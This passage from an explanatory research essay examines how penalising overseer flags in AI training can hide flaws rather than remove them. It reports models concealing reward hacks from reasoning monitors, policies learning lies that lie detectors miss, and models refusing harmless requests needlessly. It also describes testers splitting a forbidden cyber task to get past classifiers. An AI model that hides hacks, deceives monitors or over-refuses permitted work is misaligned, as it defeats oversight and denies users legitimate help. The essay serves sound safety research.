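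One reason is that the current model might almost never write the stored wrong answers, in which case making them even rarer does little to improve what it does write. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* likewise argues that failures from a different policy are not especially worth learning from. Another reason is that lowering the baseline keeps the model close to outputs for which it has evidence, much as the reference model does in PMPO. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding some imitation of all the stored answers, good and bad.

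In practice, the benefit varies by benchmark. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared the lower baseline with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, using answers from older versions of the model. Average pass@1 was 48.4 percent with the lower baseline and 46.4 percent with GRPO. The lower baseline did better on four benchmarks, including MATH-500 (79.2 percent versus 70.2 percent), but worse on three harder competition sets.

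These studies used mathematics problems with known answers, so they measured how much a model learns from each kind of verdict when the verdict is correct. Choosing between them is harder when approvals are unreliable. The complaints in an old log may be accurate but mostly concern mistakes the new model no longer makes, while the approved answers could give the model something to aim for but include errors nobody noticed. The flags would be more useful if the current model answered the same questions again and an overseer judged the new answers, but this would require another round of review.

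## Does penalising flags remove the flaws or only hide them?

Penalising flagged outputs makes them rarer, but an output can go unflagged either because it is good or because the overseer misses its flaws. Training penalises neither kind, so a fall in the number of flags doesn't show whether the policy has learned to avoid flaws or to hide them.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 outputs, of which 600 are good, 300 have a visible flaw and 100 have a hidden one. The overseer flags every visible flaw and nothing else. After training, the overseer flags only 60 outputs in 1,000. The 240 that are no longer flagged may all be good, or they may all have hidden flaws instead. They may also be split between good outputs and hidden flaws in the same 6-to-1 ratio as before training.

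| | Before training | All 240 became good | Split 6 to 1 | All 240 became hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Bad outputs | 400 | 160 | 194 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 38% | 31% | 15% |
| Approved outputs that are bad | 14% | 11% | 14% | 36% |
| An approval multiplies the odds of a good output by | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

A developer who counts flags sees the same 80 percent drop in each case. The catch rate also falls in each case, because training mostly removes the flaws that the overseer can see. An approval is therefore weaker evidence after training, even if all 240 outputs became good. In that case, approved outputs are slightly safer, but only because the policy makes fewer mistakes.

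Whether the penalty removes a flaw or hides it depends on what the policy can learn most easily, and the incentive to hide a flaw is strongest when the flaw itself earns a reward. Suppose passing the tests in a programming task earns 1 and being flagged subtracts 1. An honest attempt passes 60 percent of the time and is never flagged, while a shortcut always passes. If the overseer flags 90 percent of open shortcuts and 10 percent of concealed ones, the average rewards are 0.6 for honest work, 0.1 for an open shortcut and 0.9 for a concealed one. The penalty would stop the open shortcuts, but concealed ones would still earn a higher average reward than honest work.

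A penalty above 4 would make honesty the best choice, but it would also quadruple the penalty for honest work flagged by mistake. Raising the catch rate for concealed shortcuts to 50 percent would make honesty the best choice at the original penalty. The outcome also depends on how widely the policy explores, because it may never try a concealed shortcut.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to find reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning.

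The forum thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less common, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

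If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked the vocabulary alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the mentions to stop. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, since the quoted comparison covers only the mentions, and hacks can spread in any training run that rewards them.

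Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025. According to the summary in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), they used a monitor to penalise reasoning that indicated a plan to hack, and the model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. OpenAI applied the penalty on purpose and Google by accident, but both penalised the description of a hack, and leaving out a description is a much smaller change than learning to solve the task honestly.

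This may also be easier for some models than others. According to the same forum thread, Gemini models have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models.

### Lie detectors for reviewers

A flag can also influence training less directly, by changing how reviewers label the data. Cundy and Gleave, at the research organisation FAR.AI, tested this with Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). A detector screens answers for signs of deception, experts judge the ones it flags, and cheaper reviewers judge the rest.

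The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

The detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an answer. The researchers trained it on 5 percent of the examples, using correct labels. They then simulated the reviewers, assuming that experts prefer the truth and that lies fool the cheaper reviewers. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector missed scored 2, and a lie that it flagged scored −1. When the researchers turned these scores into preferences, a missed lie beat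 the truthful answer 73 percent of the time and a flagged lie beat it 12 percent of the time.

If the detector catches a fraction c of lies, a lie scores 2 − 3c on average, which is below the truthful answer's score of 1 whenever c is above one-third. Above that threshold, a policy that can't tell which lies will go undetected should be honest. But a policy that learns which lies go undetected can score close to 2 even when the detector catches most lies.

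Policies trained with GRPO did learn this when the catch rate was below about 70 percent. More than 85 percent of their answers were then deceptive, and nearly all of those deceptive answers escaped the detector used for labelling. The table shows three policies tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Training method | Catch rate during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
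| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Cundy and Gleave think a high catch rate works because it leaves the reward model few examples of successful lies to learn from. GRPO generally produced more deception at the same catch rate when they gave it a more accurate reward model.

The strength of the penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point also mattered. With a catch rate of about 70 percent, a strong drift penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. With a catch rate of about 90 percent, the strength of the drift penalty made much less difference.

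DPO kept deception below 25 percent at realistic catch rates. It learns from a fixed set of answers, so the model never tries new lies and learns which ones succeed. However, the model lied about 22 percent of the time before this training, so DPO's result may partly reflect how little it changed the model. DPO also tends to perform worse overall than methods like GRPO, so choosing it may make the model less capable.

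The detector did not score the policy's answers during reinforcement learning in any of these runs. The reward model learned from the labels which kinds of lies the detector missed, and the policy learned this from the reward model. Some evidence of deception remained, though. Many lies from the policy trained at a 57 percent catch rate scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more truthful answers.

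### Does the method work on larger models?

A larger model might produce activations that make lies easier to detect, but it might also be better at exploiting the detector's mistakes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested this on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that are deceptive and the detector doesn't flag. When the detector caught 99 percent of deceptive answers during labelling, undetected deception fell from 34 percent for the smallest Llama model to 14 percent for the largest.

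The detector accounts for only part of the result. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80 percent of the time and the largest less than 20 percent. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that a model's honesty just before reinforcement learning predicted its final honesty about as well as the reward model's preference for undetected lies did. At catch rates of 80 percent or less, that preference was stronger in larger models. The largest model's 14 percent rate also comes from a single run and is still about one answer in seven.

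Training against one overseer can also hide flaws from another. The researchers had GPT-4o judge whether answers were deceptive, using two sets of instructions. The older set allowed only "truthful" or "deceptive". The newer one added "ambiguous" and told GPT-4o to count misleading omissions. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the answers of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters deceptive under each set, on the same 200 prompts.

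| Stage of training | Older instructions | Newer instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| After imitating the preferred answers | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57.5% | 74.0% |

The detector's catch rate in this run was 70 percent. The gap between the two judges grew from 6.5 to 16.5 percentage points, and they disagreed on 33 of the final model's answers. A person who labelled those answers without seeing the judges' verdicts called 28 of them deceptive. The trained model often played down a problem, left it out or changed the subject, and the judge with the older instructions tended to miss this. That judge's approvals became less reliable even though neither judge influenced the training.

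Evasive answers of this kind may also be hard to detect. The detector's high catch rates were measured on lies that language models had been told to write. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested detectors on lies that models told without being instructed to. At the usual threshold, the detectors flagged only 9 percent of these lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 percent from a 70-billion-parameter one. These lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so part of the problem may be deciding what counts as a lie. But at a catch rate of 9 percent, a lie would score an average of 1.73 under the scoring scheme, compared with 1 for the truth. The labels would then reward lying even if the policy couldn't tell which lies would escape detection.

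### Rejecting whatever the detector flags

SOLiD still needs experts to judge the flagged answers. A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, applies one-sided trust directly by giving every flagged answer a score of −1, even if it is truthful.

When the detector's catch rate was at least 90 percent, SOLiD-Defer nearly matched expert review, and undetected deception was about 10 to 20 percent with both methods. The two methods differ only when the detector flags a truthful answer, which was rare. Even with the threshold set to catch every lie, the detector flagged only 10.3 percent of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers.

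Mistaken flags became much more common when the detector's training data came from somewhere else. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared detectors at a 90 percent catch rate, using two other datasets of true and false statements, MASK and TrueFalseFacts:

| Model family | Detector's training data | Truthful answers flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Same dataset | 0.3% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% |
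| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% |
| Qwen | Same dataset | 1.9% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43% to 67% |

Half of the answers in these experiments were lies, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in practice. If only 5 percent of 1,000 answers were lies, the Qwen detector trained on the same dataset would produce 45 correct flags and about 18 mistaken ones. A detector that flagged 43 percent of truthful answers would produce about 409 mistaken flags. Experts would have to review all of those answers under the original method, while SOLiD-Defer would punish them in training even though they were truthful.

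The detector had a similar problem when it was trained on other models' answers and then applied to the 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At high catch rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones. Training the detector on the model's own answers reduced the problem.

It is less clear how much mistaken flags harm SOLiD-Defer. In their summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that SOLiD-Defer matches expert review only while mistaken flags are rare. But in one test in their full paper, the detector flagged about half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers, and SOLiD-Defer still left about as much undetected deception as the original method. Cundy and Gleave had earlier seen deception rise at a 95 percent catch rate and suspected that mistaken flags were giving the reward model information about the detector. The newer experiments did not reproduce that rise.

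The scores may explain why SOLiD-Defer could work despite so many mistaken flags. Suppose the detector catches 99 percent of lies, flags half of the truthful answers, and makes its mistakes independently. When it flags both the truthful answer and the lie in a pair, they score the same and each is equally likely to win. When it flags only the lie, the truthful answer wins 88 percent of the time. Over all pairs, the truthful answer wins about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 87 percent if there were no mistaken flags. The mistaken flags make the labels noisier, but the labels still favour honesty.

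Those results measure deception, not usefulness. The researchers did not check how training affected the models' broader abilities, and a model could stop giving helpful, truthful answers without becoming more deceptive. They also tested SOLiD-Defer with borrowed detectors only on Llama models, although mistaken flags were most frequent on Qwen.

### Keeping some detectors out of training

Training a model on a detector's verdicts makes the detector a less reliable measure of how often the model misbehaves, which is the main reason to keep some detectors out of training. Google cites its accidental penalty as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Despite their successful runs, Cundy and Gleave also consider it generally unwise to optimise against monitoring measures. In their scheme, the best possible policy still lies whenever it can do so undetected.

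The reply is that training without the detector can also reward lying. In the SOLiD experiments, the cheaper reviewers preferred the lie 73 percent of the time when nothing warned them, so training on their judgements alone would teach the model to lie. Experts could review everything instead, but that would cost much more. Using a strong detector to label the data can remove most of the reward for lying.

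Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this is also safer than using the detector's score as a direct penalty during reinforcement learning, because the policy has less chance to learn to alter its activations. They describe an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which direct penalties could lead to evasion, but limiting the policy's drift or giving the penalty enough weight prevented it. This fits the programming example above, in which honesty earned more reward than concealment when the penalty was large enough and the overseer caught some of the concealed shortcuts.

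As a compromise, Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use detectors for labelling aim for a catch rate above 90 percent, prefer training methods with less exploration, and keep the policy close to an honest reference model. They also recommend monitoring the result with a second detector that isn't used for labelling. If the second detector finds more deception than the first, the policy may have learned to evade the first.

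The second detector has to notice different things from the first, however. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a new detector of the same type on the trained policy's activations, the rate of undetected deception was about the same as with the old detector. As the judge, GPT-4o found many more lies with the more detailed instructions because they included looking for omissions, which the older instructions did not.

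Developers can also weaken a separate detector without training on its verdicts. If they discard each model it flags and train again until one passes, they are selecting for models that pass. Choosing among five models applies far less pressure than thousands of training steps, but the final model's clean result is still weaker evidence than a clean result on the first attempt.

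## How does trust in flags make models refuse too much?

Refusing to answer is an easy way to avoid flags for harmful content. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The overseer never flags a refusal, but it wrongly flags a careful answer 20 percent of the time, because a list of dangerous mixtures can look like instructions. If the reward is 1 for an approval and 0 for a flag, a refusal gets 1 and a careful answer gets 0.8 on average. Training therefore favours refusal unless it subtracts more than 0.2 for a needless refusal.

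Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes four careful answers and four refusals, and the overseer flags one of the answers. The flagged answer gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven responses get +0.38 each. The advantages sum to about −1.5 for the four answers and +1.5 for the four refusals. When nothing in a group is flagged, every advantage is zero, so no group can push the policy towards answering, even though the overseer approves four answers in five overall.

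A penalty for drifting from the original model limits how much more often the model refuses. In the idealised version of RLHF used earlier to explain sycophancy, a model that originally refused this question 10 percent of the time would refuse it 45 percent of the time at an optimisation strength (β) of 10, and 86 percent at 20.

This outcome depends on the overseer both approving bad outputs and flagging good ones. The overseer approves every needless refusal, which is a bad output, so a is 1. It also flags a fifth of the good answers, so f is 0.2 and J is −0.2. Rad and colleagues' model of training predicts that bad outputs take over when J is negative. Removing every mistaken flag would only raise J to zero. For J to be positive, the overseer has to flag needless refusals more often than good answers.

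Even accurate flags can cause overcaution if the policy can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose ten questions about poisons look alike to the policy, and it should refuse only one. If the overseer flags only the answer to that one, answering all ten earns an average reward of 0.9, while refusing all ten earns 1.

Training on flags alone could also favour refusals. As in the earlier three-token example, a flagged answer loses probability mostly to whichever response was already likely, which may be a refusal if the question is sensitive. This is an inference from the mathematics. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems, where the checker would flag a refusal like any other wrong answer. The risk is probably greatest with an old file of complaints, which contains no approvals of similar answers to offset the flags.

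### Labels that make refusal the safe choice

Anthropic's early safety data is the closest real example. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful response in conversations about ordinary tasks, and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations, where they tried to make the model say something harmful. For the red-teaming conversations, training then favoured the less harmful response.

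Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. They thought that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, and that models could learn this more easily than helpfulness.

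Models learned from the labels what not to do, but got little guidance on what to do instead. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data had few examples of a skilful reply to a harmful request. The researchers wanted models to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they planned to ask workers to choose the best response in future.

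This could happen even if raters did not like refusals, because they were asked only which response was more harmful. The data did not always favour evasion. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the preference model made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance.

Disagreement between raters can add mistaken flags. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of a sample of comparisons, where random choices would have agreed on 50 percent. That sample was not limited to safety, but on safety questions mistaken flags fall mainly on answers, because some raters will object to a careful answer about drug doses while few will call a refusal harmful.

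Letting a single rater veto an answer makes this worse. Suppose three raters each independently object to a careful answer 7 percent of the time. With a veto, the answer will be labelled unsafe about 20 percent of the time, the same rate as in the cleaning example. If two must object, that falls to 1.4 percent, though the raters would also miss more unsafe answers.

A model trained on these labels may learn to react to words instead of meaning. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a benchmark, XSB, to test for this. It has 340 safe prompts that contain alarming words or expressions and 240 unsafe ones for comparison, and it marks the words in each prompt that may cause a refusal. The researchers made some of the unsafe prompts by taking a safe one and removing or changing what made it safe, so a model that relies on the alarming words alone will treat both versions alike.

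The subject of a request can have a similar effect. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) on four safety benchmarks. The models often refused harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups, but gave much weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. So a model can be overcautious on one subject and still be unsafe on another.

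### How researchers count needless refusals

A test of overcaution needs harmful requests as well as harmless ones, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. XSTest, a widely used benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) combines results on both sets into one error rate, which counts full or partial refusals of harmless prompts and full compliance with harmful ones. A model that refused everything would have an error rate of 56 percent, and one that answered everything would have 44 percent.

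The same study also uses the FalseReject benchmark, in which a language model sorts each response into direct refusal, full compliance or safe partial compliance. Offering an alternative without addressing the request counts as a refusal. Safe partial compliance counts as a success, whereas the XSTest formula counts a partial refusal as an error. A response that answers half of a question could therefore raise a model's score on FalseReject and lower it on XSTest.

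Simple counting methods also miss many refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested a program that looks for phrases such as "I cannot". In a sample of 80 refusals and 80 other responses, it caught 46 of the refusals and mislabelled one of the other responses. It missed refusals that used no standard phrase, such as a remark that a request perpetuates a stereotype. If it caught the same 57.5 percent of refusals elsewhere, a count of 10 in 100 responses would mean there were really about 17. It may catch a larger share in ordinary outputs, because many of the sampled responses came from models whose internal activity the researchers had altered, sometimes enough to produce meaningless repetition.

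OR-Bench is another common test, and its Hard-1K subset contains harmless prompts that models often refuse. *UpSafe°C* (2025) used this subset to compare an original model with two other versions, one given ordinary safety fine-tuning and one trained with the paper's own method. It also used 1,000 harmless prompts from a second benchmark, MORBench.

| Benchmark and version | Full answers | Partial refusals | Full refusals |
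|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench Hard-1K, original | 71.6% | 2.2% | 26.2% |
| OR-Bench Hard-1K, safety fine-tuning | 59.1% | 1.0% | 39.9% |
| OR-Bench Hard-1K, UpSafe°C | 60.2% | 9.7% | 30.1% |
| MORBench, original | 96.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| MORBench, safety fine-tuning | 87.6% | 0.2% | 12.2% |
| MORBench, UpSafe°C | 90.5% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Safety fine-tuning increased full refusals by half on the harder benchmark and quadrupled them on the easier one. On OR-Bench, UpSafe°C produced almost no more full answers than ordinary fine-tuning. Its advantage was that many of its refusals were partial. This may matter to users, since the median partial refusal was 2,227 characters long, compared with 48 for the median full refusal. The researchers caution that length alone doesn't prove a response is useful.

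Developers' training choices seem to have a lasting effect on how often models refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama models refused harmless requests more often, while DeepSeek and Qwen models complied with harmful ones more often. These tendencies held across generations and sizes within each family, which suggests that the goals developers set after pretraining matter more than the models' architecture.

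### Classifiers that block requests

Some refusals come from a separate classifier that reads the conversation and blocks it if it seems dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such classifiers, which learn from synthetic examples based on written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic.

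The 0.38 percent figure is a share of all traffic, including any harmful requests. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks can't be much higher overall, but it can still be very high for some users. The 2025 system wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26 percent of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. If questions like the GPQA ones made up one in a thousand requests, blocking a quarter of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so a developer who watched only that rate could easily overlook the problem.

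Among classifiers equally resistant to attack, larger ones generally made fewer of these mistakes. The researchers therefore think much of the problem comes from classifiers' limited ability to judge difficult chemistry, and that better classifiers should fix this.

In the 2026 system, a first flag triggers a second check. A classifier that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first classifier escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. Refusing everything the first classifier escalated would have caused about 110 times as many refusals.

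The improvement since 2025 is probably smaller than the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent suggests, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The newer system also seems harder to defeat. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the newer system, though one is too few to estimate a rate precisely.

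### How often current models refuse harmless requests

The best recent models rarely refuse harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested each model twice, once through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt and once with the instructions used on claude.ai. The table shows how often each model gave a response the grader considered harmful and how often it refused a harmless request.

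| Model | Harmful responses, API → website | Needless refusals, API → website |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% |

Adding the website's instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The tradeoff varies by model. On the website, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful responses than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 and also refused fewer harmless requests.

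Some of the responses flagged as harmful may not be harmful. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades strictly to see more kinds of failure, and it marked down many responses for procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. Strict grading is reasonable in a test whose results people will interpret, but using the same grades as a training reward could teach a model to withhold advice that protects drug users.

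OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary, judgmental caveats.

On cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused to screen 76.4 percent of the toxins and 6.6 percent of the harmless sequences.

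If refusals counted as flags, J would be 0.45 for Sonnet 5 and 0.70 for Opus 4.8. If one sequence in a hundred were a toxin, about 2 percent of Sonnet 5's refusals would be for toxins, compared with about 10 percent of Opus 4.8's. But a refusal doesn't show that the model identified the sequence as dangerous. The paper therefore reports results both with refusals counted as flags and with refusals left out, and the measured share of toxins caught differs roughly tenfold between the two.

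Anthropic's low refusal rates are also measured without the classifiers it adds when it releases a model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found before Fable 5's launch that about 8 percent of its tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. A model that almost never refuses harmless requests in its developer's tests can therefore still be unusable for some specialists.

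Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. After testing Fable 5.1, the biology software company LatchBio reported that the safeguards still refused many biology queries, including harmless ones. On most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had started its analysis. A typical refusal came after four commands, when the user had already spent time and money.

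Whether a refusal counts as a mistake depends on how mistakes are defined. Anthropic defines a classifier's false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". If Anthropic deliberately blocks a type of virology question, a legitimate virologist who asks one is refused needlessly, but the refusal does not count as a false positive.

### Making refusal less attractive

Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data discourages a model from relying on alarming words. In the example of ten poison questions, the policy refused everything because it could not tell the questions apart. Pairs like those in XSB could teach it the difference, but only if the overseer rewards answering the harmless version instead of approving every refusal. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar approach for classifiers, using synthetic examples to teach them to tell harmful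 from harmless.

Developers can also count needless refusals as failures. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful and transparent response to the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Suppose raters compare the careful answer about cleaning products with a refusal. They wrongly judge the answer harmful 20 percent of the time and see no difference in harm the other 80 percent. If they choose at random when they see no difference, the refusal wins 60 percent of the time. If they follow the instruction, it wins only 20 percent of the time, so training favours the answer even though mistaken flags are just as common.

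The Anthropic researchers used this instruction to compare finished models. The rating of the earlier model trained for harmlessness fell late in training, probably because the model was becoming more evasive. The model trained with their new method was almost never evasive and gave harmless, nuanced responses to most red-teaming prompts. That model also learned from another model's judgements about harm, so we can't tell from this comparison how much a rule against evasion would achieve on its own.

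A penalty for refusals works only if the overseer can recognise them. A developer who used the phrase-matching program from *Look Before You Steer* would penalise "I cannot" but often miss a polite change of subject. The policy could then learn to refuse in ways the program misses, much as other policies have learned to hide shortcuts and lies. The penalty must also apply only to refusals of harmless requests, so the overseer has to judge the request as well as the response.

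OpenAI's safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), judges whether a model's output is safe, so it depends less on guessing what the user intends. Older refusal training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. In safe-completion training, the model first learns to reason about written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing to a safer alternative.

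Some invented values show why this changes the incentive. Suppose a full answer is worth 1, a partial answer 0.6, a useful redirection 0.3 and a bare refusal 0. Suppose also that the overseer wrongly flags the full answer about cleaning products 20 percent of the time, but for a minor fault with a penalty of 0.2. That answer still earns 0.96 on average. If a full answer to another request would be dangerous and carry a penalty of 5, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details earns the most. A bare refusal is the best choice only if every kind of help is unsafe enough to cancel its value.

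OpenAI tested safe-completion training in controlled experiments and also compared GPT-5, which was trained this way, with the older o3 model. Safe-completion models were safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, their mistakes were less severe, and they were substantially more helpful. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence that the training method caused the improvement.

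An overseer that judges outputs one at a time can miss harm that arises only when someone combines them. When outside testers examined Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, they sometimes split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed and that each looked defensive, educational or harmless. In ten such sessions they obtained four working exploits, each with help from a less capable model. To catch this misuse, the overseer has to consider the wider context, which can again lead it to suspect legitimate users.

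### When overcaution may be worth the cost

The argument for accepting some needless refusals is strongest when a single mistake could cause severe harm. If giving a harmful answer is 10,000 times as bad as withholding a good one, blocking a request is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds about one in 10,000, even if almost every blocked request is harmless.

Anthropic makes a version of this argument for Fable 5.1. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber capabilities, and it accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless work while it works on them. It tries to block less of that work by targeting activities that help attackers more than defenders. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to be working with.

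Whether a refusal is justified depends on how much harm it prevents. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, refusing prevents little harm and still denies legitimate users an answer. In cybersecurity, needless refusals can also cause harm by leaving defenders with unfixed weaknesses. These objections to refusing are weaker for rare knowledge about biological weapons, where the possible harm is much greater and few ordinary users need the information.

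Developers can also reduce the harm from a mistaken flag by sending the blocked question to an older model, which gives the user a worse answer instead of none. Checking who is asking can help too, because the same request is less likely to be dangerous from a vetted laboratory than from an anonymous account. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

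If some overcaution is justified, it is usually better to put it in a separate classifier than to train it into the policy. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology blocks while the model was in use, and it can apply different rules to different customers. A policy that learns to refuse during training may also refuse on subjects where the possible harm is slight, and correcting that may require more training.

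## Why do mistaken flags go uncorrected?

A mistaken flag is harder to discover than a mistaken approval. If a flag makes the policy stop producing a kind of output, the overseer gets no new examples to judge, and the mistake goes uncorrected. After a mistaken approval, the policy keeps producing that kind of output, so the overseer keeps judging it and can notice the mistake later.

Suppose a learner sorts answers into kinds, such as answers that list dangerous mixtures of cleaning products. It drops a kind for good if the overseer flags at least two of its first three examples. The overseer flags 20 percent of good answers (f = 0.2) and 60 percent of bad ones, and its errors are random. The chance that the learner drops a wholly harmless kind is

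3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 percent

and the chance that it keeps a wholly bad kind is

3 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4³ = 35.2 percent

The learner can correct mistaken approvals because it keeps seeing examples of the kinds it kept, even though these mistakes look like the bigger problem after three examples. If it keeps a running count and drops any kind once flags outnumber approvals, it will eventually drop all the bad ones, after about 12 more examples on average. It will also drop a few more harmless kinds by chance, bringing the total permanently lost to about 13 percent.

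Uncorrected mistaken flags do more harm when the policy has few good alternatives to the flagged answer. A policy with five equally good kinds of answer to a question will almost never stop producing all five. But if the only useful answer has to name a drug dose, and the policy has learned to avoid naming doses, the user gets a worse answer.

### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and economists call this pattern the hot stove effect. Fujikawa traces the idea to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one (*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*).

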